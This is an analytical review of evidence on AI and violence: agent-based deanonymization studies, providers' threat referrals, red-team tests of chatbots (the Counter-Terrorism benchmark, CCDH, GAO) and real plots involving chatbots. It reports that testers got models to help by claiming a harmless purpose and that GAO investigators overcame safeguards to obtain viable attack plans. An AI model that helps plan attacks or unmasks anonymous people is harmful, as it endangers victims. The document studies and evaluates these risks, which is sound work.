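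### The falling cost of identifying people online

AI has clearly made it easier to work out who somebody is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent descriptions of people who post on the forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed, and asked it to identify them. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) used simulated location data based on the real homes and workplaces of consenting volunteers. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 combinations of models and settings on invented interviews based on real people.

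| Study | People to identify | Identified correctly | Share of names given that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Thees and colleagues | 43 | 42% | 95% |
| Wen and Li | 822 | 47–48% (five best setups) | 89–97% when the model was confident (six setups) |

Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per attempt, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Thees and colleagues paid an average of $2.24 per attempt, or about $5.35 per correct name, and each attempt took 17 minutes. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports less than 50 cents and about four minutes per attempt on anonymised interviews with scientists.

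AI agents mainly make identifying people cheaper and faster. Lermen and colleagues say their agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, but took minutes where a person might take hours. Thees and colleagues, who already knew who the 43 volunteers were, searched the web by hand and judged that 25 of them could be identified. The agents named 18 of those 25.

The effort needed to trace people used to protect anyone who posted under a false name, including people who had left a violent partner or received threats. It was always weaker protection against a stalker obsessed with one person, who might be willing to spend weeks searching. Easier identification probably matters more when the pursuer would otherwise have lost interest, or is threatening many people at once. Location data adds a further danger, because once a name is attached to a record, the whole record shows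 where that person has been. If a model picks the wrong name, the threats may reach someone with no connection to the dispute.

People who are trying to hide should be harder to identify than these test subjects. The Hacker News users had linked to their own professional profiles, and the people whose interviews Wen and Li studied had answered questions in public under their real identities. Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rate may overstate the rate for the average user. Many planned attacks also don't require unmasking an anonymous person, because the victim is a public figure or somebody the attacker knows.

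Safeguards reduced the danger but did not remove it. Wen and Li found that privacy instructions cut the models' average accuracy from 75% to 22% on a sample of interviews that at least one model could identify. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already come across the name while searching. Two of their five best setups used open-weight models.

The same methods could help police identify who sent an anonymous threat. Lermen and colleagues' agent was wrong about roughly one in ten of the names it supplied, so police would need other evidence before acting on a name.

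### Does the chance of being caught deter attackers?

In his 2013 review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. This suggests that a 20% chance of ten years in prison deters more than a 10% chance of twenty years, even though the expected sentence is two years in both cases. Nagin also found little evidence that making long sentences longer prevents much crime. If AI made attackers less likely to be identified, harsher sentences would therefore be a poor way to compensate.

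Deterrence depends on the risk people believe they face, so if they wrongly believe an agent will conceal their role, more of them could attempt attacks even if attackers are no harder to identify.

Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, and it applies poorly to attackers who expect to die at the scene. It applies better to someone who pays for a killing and hopes to return to normal life, because that person has good reason to fear being identified. An AI agent that resembled a hired accomplice would serve this second kind of offender.

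### More steps, but more records

Delegation puts other people, and now software, between the person who wants an attack and the person who commits it. Mouzos and Venditto note that a hired killer usually has no previous connection with the victim, which obscures the relationship police would normally investigate. Detectives instead look for people who had a motive. An AI agent would add another intermediary but would not make the motive harder to find.

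Each human helper is also a possible witness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plot needs three helpers, and each has an independent 20% chance of alerting the police. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If an agent on a monitored service organises the same three people, and the company running it has a 30% chance of noticing, the chance of exposure rises to 64%. If the agent replaces two of the helpers, it falls to 44%. Whether an agent makes attackers harder to identify depends on whether it works with human helpers or replaces them, and on how closely the company monitors its service.

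A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can keep records and look for threats. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine conversations in which its systems detect a plan to harm others, and that it may inform the police if the reviewers judge the danger imminent. Privately run open-weight models lack this monitoring.

Police have acted on at least two sets of chatbot conversations in 2026. Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026), a second-hand account in Ukrainian, describes one case in Florida. A 25-year-old bank analyst told ChatGPT in detail that he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems detected the messages, and the information reached the FBI, which brought in local investigators. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring and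 a ban on contacting the woman.

In the other case, Australian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Sydney on 18 October 2026 after Interpol flagged his conversations with Claude. Singh (2026) reports in *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* that he allegedly told Claude he would shoot children at a childcare centre near his home. Prosecutors warned of a "catastrophic" outcome if he were released. His lawyer called the messages a stress-induced outburst that began when the man tried to use Claude to treat an ear infection. Police charged him with using a communications service to menace, harass or offend, and he was held for a mental health assessment. He has not been convicted, and Singh does not say who alerted Interpol.

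The Florida case is the stronger evidence that a provider's report can interrupt something dangerous, because investigators said the man was already stalking the woman. But the stalking also means that she or someone close to her might have alerted the police without OpenAI. In the Sydney case, Singh describes no sign of danger besides the conversations, and the court has not yet decided how seriously to take them. Nothing in either case indicates that a chatbot made an attack easier to carry out. Both men disclosed an alleged intention to a chatbot whose conversations other people could check, as earlier attackers had disclosed theirs to friends.

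Two cases cannot show how often such reports are false alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service has 50 million users and 100 of them discuss an attack they are actually planning. Its software flags 90 of the 100, along with one in 50,000 of the other users. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged users are planning an attack. Suppose human reviewers then dismiss 95% of the false alarms but also 20% of the real cases. The company would report 122 people, of whom 72 are planning an attack and 50 are not. It would miss the other 28 people who are planning one.

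The only false-alarm rate in the research on agents hiring people looks much better, but it comes from an easier test. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, one of them wrongly. They wrote the rules after labelling those same listings, so the rules would probably make more errors on new ones. Also, most of the abuse they found was fraud or fake social media activity, which is easier to recognise from a job advertisement than a violent intention is from a conversation.

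Researchers would need more than a published total of referrals to judge how well the service identifies dangerous people. In the invented example, the total would be 122 whether 72 of the people reported were dangerous or only two. Researchers would also need to know what police found when they followed up each report, and how many people later arrested for planning violence had used the service without being flagged.

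## What do tests of AI models measure?

A provider's referrals cover only the users it noticed. Outside testers study how AI systems respond to dangerous requests more generally by posing as dangerous users and judging the replies. Three such tests drew wide attention in 2026. Their headline figures are not directly comparable because the testers asked different questions and used different standards for what counted as help.

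Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist use of the internet, built and paid for the largest of these tests, the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the July press release that introduced the benchmark, covers 27 models and nearly 2,500 responses. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The questions covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had listed, and each request came in three versions that differed only in the user's stated purpose.

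The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, worked with CNN to test ten consumer chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, they used two accounts, one in the United States and one in Ireland. Desmarais (2026) counts nine scenarios instead of 18, presumably because the researchers ran each one in both countries.

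The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to obtain whole plans. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its investigators randomly assigned each of the four most used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to a scenario involving either mass casualties or economic harm. They worked covertly in spring 2026, and GAO released the results in November without revealing which platform had produced which plan.

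### How often models agree to help

In CCDH's test, chatbots offered the supposed attacker actionable assistance in 75.8% of 720 responses and directly refused in 18.9%, according to a news summary titled *Study*. Results varied widely by chatbot. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

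Models in the benchmark refused much more often, 57% of the time. The gap was even wider when users indicated their intentions. CCDH's researchers signalled an interest in violence and still got help about three quarters of the time, whereas models in the benchmark complied with only 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose. Models may miss a hint more easily than an open statement, and the two tests also covered different products and questions. CCDH also counted some ordinary public information as help, such as a map, which there is less reason to withhold than technical instructions.

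Even within one test, the refusal rate depends on how the grader defines a refusal. In 15% of the benchmark's responses, the model began by refusing but then supplied the content anyway. A grader who read only the first sentence would have recorded a refusal rate of 72% instead of 57%. Tech Against Terrorism argues that refusal rates are a poor measure of safety because they count trivial and serious lapses equally.

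Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the user gave a harmless purpose for the same technical request. The organisation regards this as a structural weakness, since the safeguards rely on a claim that the model cannot check. But the stated purpose is also evidence of the user's intent. Most people who ask about terrorism are not terrorists, and a model that ignored what they said would have to refuse many legitimate users or help more of the openly violent ones. The result therefore shows how easily the models' willingness to help changes, but not how often such a change would help an attacker.

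The benchmark found some of the weakest safeguards on topics involving AI agents. Models refused about 80% of requests in one well-protected category but complied with roughly two thirds of those in a group of topics that included agentic planning and autonomous operations. The organisation suspects that developers built safeguards around the questions they expected. Models may also have complied because requests about organising a task look much like ordinary work. The models had no tools, so the benchmark tested only what they would write about such operations, not whether an agent could carry out any part of a plan.

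The average over 27 models also differs from the chance that a typical user will get help, because it counts each model equally however many people use it. The sample contained 23 open-weight models and four closed ones, from small systems to large flagships. Two were versions whose safety training third parties had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two raised the average only a little. If about a third of all responses gave usable help, the other 25 models must still have averaged at least 28%.

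The rankings of individual models are less certain. The nearly 2,500 responses amount to about 92 per model, so a 33% rate for any one model has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that openness did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. That holds for the models as their developers released them, but an open-weight model's good ranking offers little reassurance about altered copies.

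CCDH's sample is smaller still, with about 72 responses per chatbot, or four for each of the 18 scenarios. Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The gap between 97% help and 76% discouragement is far too large to be chance, but small differences between chatbots in the middle of the table could easily be.

Refusal counts also don't measure whether a reply weakens or strengthens the user's resolve. IBTimes UK reported that Claude usually tried to discourage the user, while Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

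### Comparing answers with a web search

To check whether users could have found the same material elsewhere, the benchmark's designers used software to run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added. They judged that about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what an ordinary search would provide.

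In these figures, willingness to help was more common than uplift. About 43% of responses fell short of a full refusal, but only about 33% gave usable help. Nearly a quarter of the responses that were not full refusals therefore gave the user little or nothing beyond what a search would have supplied. Counting every such response as uplift would overstate the benchmark's own estimate by about 30%.

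On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information. That count is harder to interpret than the overall share, because a model that is asked more questions is more likely to give at least one such answer. The count also doesn't distinguish models that did so once from models that did so every time.

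The web search gives the benchmark a baseline for what people could find without AI, which a plain count of helpful replies lacks. But the search agent is itself a form of AI, so the baseline is only approximate. The comparison understates how much a chatbot would help a beginner if the agent found more than the beginner would have found alone, and overstates it if the agent missed what a patient person would eventually have found.

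The grading adds further uncertainty because Tech Against Terrorism did it itself, and its press release gives no figure for how often graders agreed. People who don't know the subject can mistake a confident error for expert help, and the designers accept that graders need to check accuracy where these weapons are involved. The organisation also offers to help developers build its list of misuses into their own tests, so it has some interest in showing that existing tests are inadequate. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but they would be more convincing if a second team graded the same responses.

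### Plans that experts judged viable

GAO's investigators obtained a plan from every platform, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators overcame them. The investigators then worked with experts to decide which parts of the plans they could safely check, and verified the information through research and interviews. They consulted the commander of a bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

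Outside experts judged the substance of these plans, so the test is better evidence of a usable result than a count of how often the platforms agreed to answer. It is poor evidence of how often an attempt would succeed, because the investigators tested each platform only once. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed about one time in sixteen. Each platform also faced only one of the two scenarios, so the results cannot be used to rank the four platforms.

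It is uncertain whether a person without expertise could have done the same. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators knew how to deal with the safeguards they encountered. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the agency sent more than 300 prompts to one company's model. If the investigators sent them all within the 12 hours, they averaged more than 25 an hour, which suggests persistence and a clear idea of what to ask next. A beginner would also have had no panel of experts to confirm which parts of the plan were sound.

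The claim that AI saves time needs its own comparison. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* states that the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The tests had a 12-hour limit, but the summary describes no group that attempted the same plans without AI. The time needed without AI also depends on the planner's experience. An experienced investigator with a search engine might need a few days for a task that would take a beginner months.

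AI that greatly shortens research may still lead to few additional attacks if attackers seldom give up or get caught while working at a computer. According to FedScoop, the agency concluded that it could have caused grave harm "had we been malicious actors and carried out the plans". The investigators rightly attempted none of the steps that come after planning.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, drew a stronger conclusion, calling the threat "no longer theoretical" and saying a major attack planned with AI was a question of when. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January and plans hearings on AI risks. The tests support her concern about safeguards, but they do not show how many people would use such a plan or succeed with it.

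### The developers' replies

All four companies replied to GAO in writing. They said they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection, and had improved their products since the spring. They generally acknowledged that models make mistakes and that no technology can stop every misuse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it designs its safeguards assuming that any single one can fail, and it disputed the comparison between models.

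The improvements may be real, but someone would have to repeat the tests on newer versions to confirm them. The argument about layers is a fair objection to treating one harmful answer as a complete failure, since a later layer might still catch the user. For instance, a suspended account can alert the company to someone who already has an answer. The argument is weaker against GAO's result, because the investigators got past enough layers to finish their plans.

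One company told the agency that its model had given benign answers to about a third of the 300 or more prompts, refused another third, and redirected the user towards something less harmful in the rest. Kevin Walsh, who directs such audits at GAO, replied that the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted, so the model failed by the agency's measure. The company's three categories cover almost all the prompts and include no harmful answers, so either the fractions are rounded or the two sides judged some of the same answers differently.

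### Do single questions understate the risk?

The benchmark's designers call their figures a lower bound because people who are refused often ask again, and single questions don't measure what a longer conversation would yield. They also argue that a model could help over a long exchange even if no single answer is decisive, by correcting a series of small mistakes, easing the user's hesitation and making the user feel that someone takes the project seriously.

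Arithmetic supports the first part of this argument. If a model refuses 57% of requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that it answers at least one of five attempts is 1 − 0.57⁵, or 94%. In practice, a model that has refused a request once is likely to refuse it again, and repeated attempts may get the user suspended. If the model always gave the same response, the chance would stay at 43%, so the true figure is probably between 43% and 94%.

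Claude's results support the same conclusion. It ranked among the safest models in the benchmark and usually discouraged the CCDH testers who posed as teenagers, but GAO's investigators obtained a viable plan from it and three other platforms. The tests used different tasks and may have used different model versions, but a good score on single questions evidently does not guarantee that a model will resist a skilled and persistent user.

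But a lower bound on what models will tell a persistent user isn't a lower bound on harm, because a longer conversation also gives the provider more chances to notice misuse and the model more chances to mislead the user. Small nudges could plausibly add up, but a benchmark of single questions can't test whether they do.

### Refusals, plans and human performance

A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses certain requests. A plan that experts judge viable shows what a particular user got from a model. Measuring marginal uplift requires comparing people who use the AI with people who work without it, as trials in biology have done.

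These results can disagree even about which of two models is more dangerous. Suppose that three groups of 100 beginners attempt the same harmless planning task, and that experts decide whose plans would work. One group has only a search engine. Another also has a cautious AI that refuses most requests, and the last has a willing AI that often gives wrong answers with great confidence. The figures are invented:

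| | Search engine only | With the cautious AI | With the willing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the AI refuses | – | 60% | 0% |
| Can a skilled investigator obtain a viable plan? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beginners whose plans would work | 60 | 63 | 50 |
| Marginal uplift | – | +3 percentage points | −10 percentage points |

Only the cautious AI helps beginners. Those who use the willing AI do worse than they would with a search engine. But the refusal rate makes the willing AI look far more dangerous, and the investigator's test shows no difference between the two. If the willing AI's developer corrected its mistakes, its uplift could rise steeply while its refusal rate stayed at zero.

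The help an AI agent gives is even harder to measure, because the agent may finish a task that its user never learns to do. Asking beginners to explain the plan afterwards would then miss most of that help. A test would need to compare how often people complete the task with the agent and how often they complete it alone. Refusal rates and expert opinions of written plans don't measure that difference.

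## What do real plots show about AI's contribution?

Tests with invented users show what a chatbot will say, but not what people who intend violence do with its answers. Studying that requires real plots, which several organisations have collected since 2025. One researcher has also interviewed former militants about how they used AI.

### Collections of plots

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in October 2026, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 in which AI helped with preparation, and analyses twelve. It leaves aside AI's more common use in propaganda. Information about some of the plots is limited. In late August, for example, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged he had used AI in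 the "potential planning", but they have released few other details.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker that also covers mass violence without a terrorist motive. By July 2026 it contained more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The organisation announced these totals alongside its benchmark but didn't list the cases or explain how it found them, so nobody else can check how many also appear in ICCT's collection.

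*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) had already reported a rise in such cases. The individual cases vary. The table draws on *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026), *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (Broekaert and Clarke), DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), and CSIS.

| Case | What happened | Reported use of a chatbot | Source |
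|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, April 2025 | Police arrested an 18-year-old but found no imminent plot | Violent fantasies and questions about explosives | Broekaert and Clarke |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | A 16-year-old stabbed three classmates | Help during six months of preparation and with a manifesto | Varga; DW |
| Palm Springs, California, 2025 | A man bombed a fertility clinic | Research for the attack | Varga |
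| Tira, Israel, 2025 | A 16-year-old tried to stab police officers | Questions about methods | Varga |
| Delhi, November 2025 | A bomb killed several people | Research, alongside YouTube | CSIS |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | An 18-year-old killed eight people | Months of conversation, in which the chatbot allegedly became a confidant | Varga |

The last entry rests on lawsuits against OpenAI, and the plaintiffs have reason to stress the chatbot's role. Some reported uses of AI gave no practical help. For example, DW mentions that the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities, which may reflect his state of mind.

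The case closest to an assassination happened before ChatGPT was released. On Christmas Day 2021, a man with a crossbow entered the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Varga reports that the man had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot and treated it as a partner. If the chatbot contributed, it probably strengthened his resolve, and searching his messages for technical help would miss that.

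### What former Boko Haram members described

Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University asked former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, what they had done. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people. They came from both of the movement's rival factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that she had by then worked on the subject for almost a decade, and that she credits this for people's willingness to talk.

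The interviewees said the factions used six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, to plan attacks, solve problems with weapons, keep operations secret and review what had gone wrong afterwards. Former ISWAP members said foreign jihadists visited between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, at one point teaching 30 to 50 people together. Both factions set up specialist units to put questions to the chatbots. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and sent their questions to a commander or a unit member.

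Several interviewees believed that AI had made the group more effective. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and had since learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. Smaller units may well have saved fighters' lives, but the comment doesn't show whether the attacks did more harm to others. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another interviewee as telling Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Yet when ISWAP used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film, 18 fighters died in training and 8 made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

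According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The interviews could not easily have settled either point, because the foreign trainers also brought laptops and gave continuing support, and the fighters gained experience over the same years. An interviewee who saw attacks improve could not tell how much the chatbot had contributed. Former members may also overrate a tool that impressed them, or find it convenient to blame the chatbot.

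The interviews are much stronger evidence about whether the group used AI. Members of two rival factions gave similar accounts of training, specialist units and restricted access, and had little reason to coordinate a story. But the 57 interviews were with only 27 people, so they are not all independent reports, and some of the interviewees may have attended the same training session.

Boko Haram is also an insurgent army, with people to spare for operating chatbots and testing what they suggest. A lone actor has no such help, which could make a chatbot more valuable, because there is nobody else to ask, or less valuable, because nobody will catch its mistakes.

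### Chatbots so far, and few signs of agents or robots

The twelve plots ICCT examined all involved chatbots, as did the uses Juelich's interviewees described. Tech Against Terrorism calls AI an "operational assistant" in its cases but does not say whether any system took actions itself. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes AI "automating operational planning" in terrorist groups, but in the Boko Haram accounts, people asked the questions, passed on the answers and did the work.

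Broekaert and Clarke report that terrorists have not yet used a self-driving car to deliver explosives, and that there is no clear evidence of Islamic State using autonomous weapons or AI-guided drones. The one possible exception they mention is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel. Two researchers suspect, from what the group's drones can do, that it has used open-weight models to help modify them. Broekaert and Clarke want more evidence before accepting this. Even if it is right, AI would have helped people modify drones rather than control them during an attack.

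The attackers in Pirkkala, Tira and Tumbler Ridge were all at the scene, so we can learn almost nothing from the known cases about whether AI can help attackers cause harm from a distance or after a delay. The cases also don't show that agents and robots will stay rare in attacks, because most of the plots took place when capable agents were new or did not yet exist.

### The Las Vegas explosion

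On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented truck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, and the truck exploded. Seven bystanders had minor injuries. Varga lists the case first among AI-linked incidents.

Las Vegas police announced six days later that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT questions while preparing. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game-changer" and said he knew of no earlier U.S. case of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given only information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

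These statements do not contradict each other. The police established that Livelsberger used the chatbot, and OpenAI described what it told him. Neither established what he would have done without it. Public information can take days to find, or it can be so easy to find that the chatbot saved him only a few minutes. The warnings evidently did not stop him, but that does not mean the answers helped.

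His background makes it harder to judge how much ChatGPT added. A Special Forces soldier probably had less to learn from it than most people would, but he did ask, so perhaps he lacked some knowledge or wanted reassurance. The FBI described the case as an apparent suicide by a decorated veteran with post-traumatic stress, and the police did not suggest that ChatGPT had given him the idea.

A timeline of the full conversation, his web searches and his purchases would show whether he changed anything after receiving an answer, so it would be much better evidence than a list of questions. It still could not show whether, without the AI, he would have found another source, given up, or gone ahead with a plan that did either more or less harm.

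The case also shows why deaths linked to AI are hard to count. Livelsberger, who shot himself, was the only person who died, and careful researchers could disagree about whether to include him in the total.

### Why a death linked to AI is not a death caused by it

A researcher can count a death as linked to AI just by knowing that the attacker used AI at some point, but counting it as caused by AI also requires judging that the victim would have lived if the attacker had not had it. Suppose that attackers who used AI killed 70 people. If the same attackers would have killed 60 without it, AI added ten deaths. If they would have killed 75, because AI's bad advice weakened some of their attacks, AI prevented five. Tech Against Terrorism's total corresponds to the 70, and nobody can observe how many people the attackers would have killed without AI. The total may also be too low, since AI may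 have played a part in some attacks without anyone discovering it.

*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before the Delhi bombing. According to CSIS, Indian investigators state in their charge sheet that the main accused learned from both YouTube and ChatGPT. If the videos alone would have been enough, ChatGPT added nothing to the death toll, even though every death in the attack is linked to ChatGPT.

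The distinction is easily lost in retelling. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an automated summary that first describes harm "linked to AI use" and then calls AI's role "pivotal", on the grounds that AI supplied information that helped. The entry does not address whether the attackers could have got that information elsewhere.

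AI-linked cases will also increase as more people use chatbots, whether or not chatbots help attackers. Suppose there are 100 plots a year, and plotters use chatbots for planning about as often as other people use them for ordinary projects. If that rate rises from 10% to 50%, AI-linked plots rise from 10 to 50 while the total stays at 100. In DW's report, Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, doubts that AI will lead to many more attacks but expects many more attacks to involve it. The surge that Broekaert and Webber found is equally consistent with his view and with AI making attacks easier.

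Dass adds that chatbots now partly do the job of "virtual planners", militants in conflict zones who coached attackers over social media. A chatbot may add little for someone who would otherwise have found such a coach, but it could add much more for someone whom no militant would have trusted or noticed.

### How cases come to light

Some AI users are more likely to be arrested than others. Commercial chatbots keep records that can help police, while privately run open-weight models leave no records with a provider, an advantage that Broekaert and Clarke saw Islamic State supporters discussing. The collections therefore probably overrepresent careless users of well-known chatbots. If careless people are also worse at planning, the collections will understate what AI can do for a competent attacker.

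They also leave out people whom AI kept from attacking. If a chatbot talks somebody out of violence, there is no attack and usually no arrest. Someone who planned an attack but lost interest because bad advice delayed him would be missing for the same reason.

Press coverage distorts the record in a different way. Reporters treat a suspect's use of ChatGPT as news but seldom mention a suspect's use of a search engine. Nobody tracks plots that relied on search engines, so the AI-assisted plots have no comparison group. Suppose that 12 of 30 AI-assisted plots, or 40%, ended in an attack. AI might have helped the plotters if 30% of comparable plots without AI ended in an attack, or hindered them if 50% did. Researchers cannot tell which is true from a collection that contains only AI-assisted plots, however large it grows.

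Chat logs would help show what AI contributed to a plot, but the authorities often withhold them. DW notes that it is often hard to know how an attacker used AI because security agencies do not release the information. The details that do become public tend to be the attacker's questions, because these are evidence of intent, but the model's answers matter more for measuring uplift. In the Vienna case, public reports do not explain whether or how the teenager got past the model's safeguards, so it is unclear whether he received any help.

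Varga, who sells a monitoring product, argues that counterterrorism agencies have a blind spot because, in nearly every case on his list, they could not see the use of AI. But he chose most of his cases from attacks that went ahead, which leaves out plots that were discovered in time, such as the one OpenAI's systems helped to expose in Florida. His list is good evidence that the blind spot exists, but not of its size.

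### Greater efficiency or a transformation?

Researchers disagree about what the cases mean. Broekaert and Clarke argue that AI has so far extended what militants already did, by speeding up their propaganda and making planning somewhat easier, but has not changed the logic of their operations. They say terrorists adopt technology gradually, with early failures, a period of improvement and then a breakthrough that defenders try to counter. CSIS likewise expects results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary", mainly a modest gain in competence among less capable attackers. It points out that untrained people often fail because of stress or inexperience, which advice cannot fix.

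No published case shows an attack that would have been impossible without AI. The attackers in these cases used knives, guns and bombs. Even the Boko Haram factions, which had trained staff and several chatbots, kept to conventional violence.

The claim that adoption is slow has less support. Broekaert and Clarke studied Islamic State's online networks, where they first saw supporters making AI images in about 2023. The group's Afghan branch published guidance on using AI in June 2025, called AI use a religious duty, and then withdrew that description as a mistake. Such material makes militants look hesitant and amateurish. But Juelich reports that foreign operatives were training ISWAP commanders to use AI in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Broekaert and Clarke also expect supporters to experiment first and organisations to approve later, whereas in ISWAP the training began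 with commanders. Propaganda seems to be a poor guide to how quickly a group adopts AI for its operations.

Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, is more worried. He concedes in DW's report that a determined person will eventually find most information, but argues that chatbots change the "speed, ease and comprehensiveness" of the search, so people who lacked the time or ability can now get further. He also thinks a chatbot that answers follow-up questions is closer to a coach than a manual. CTC's *A View from the CT Foxhole* discloses that Hadley also runs an AI consultancy, which gives him another interest in the subject besides his organisation's benchmark.

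The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. In Thred's *Terrorists are leveraging AI and its becoming harder to stay ahead*, Hadley himself says that terrorists use AI to speed up existing activities rather than revolutionise what they can do. Broekaert and Clarke warn that small efficiencies can compound into large effects. The two sides differ mostly on how much weight to give to gains that nobody has measured.

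Small gains from AI add up if they come at steps where plotters would otherwise fail or give up. The Pirkkala attacker used a chatbot for six months. He may have used it to overcome one obstacle after another, or he may have been determined from the start and found it a convenient place to write.

Another argument for concern is that arrests and publications lag behind attackers' use of AI, and the cases offer some support for it. Investigators filed the Delhi charge sheet six months after the bombing, and the public learned of ISWAP's 2023 training only in July 2026. The collections therefore describe attackers' use of older systems. But the lag doesn't show whether the missing cases would raise or lower estimates of AI's contribution. If AI-assisted plots are increasing, today's collections will understate their number. They could still overstate how much AI helps, because the press is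 more likely to report a striking success than a plotter who got nothing useful from a chatbot.

### What attack statistics could show

If AI were causing many more attacks, national totals should eventually rise. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries, most of them published in 2025, and found that security services saw a threat that was "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". This is some evidence against a sudden, very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

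Suppose a country has 50 attacks a year, and AI raises the true rate by 20%, to 60. Assume that attacks occur independently at a steady rate, so that the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A researcher compares some years before AI with the same number of years after it. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the study's power), and no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference when none exists. The number of years she needs on each side is approximately:

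**(1.96 + 0.84)² × (50 + 60) ÷ (60 − 50)² = 8.6**

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The sum 50 + 60 is the variance of the difference between two single years, and the denominator is the square of the rise she hopes to detect. Rounding up, she needs nine years before and nine after. Over nine years she would expect 450 attacks without the rise and 540 with it, and chance alone would typically move that gap of 90 by about 31. With only one year on each side, she would expect a gap of ten, which chance would typically move by about ten, and she would detect the rise only about one time in six.

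Clustering makes this worse. One attack can inspire others, as successful hijackings did around 1970, and a single group can carry out a whole campaign. If attacks came in groups of three, 50 attacks would contain only about 17 independent events. The yearly total would have three times the variance, and the study would need three times as many years:

| True rise from 50 attacks a year | Years needed on each side if attacks are independent | Years needed if they come in threes |
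|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 99 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 26 |
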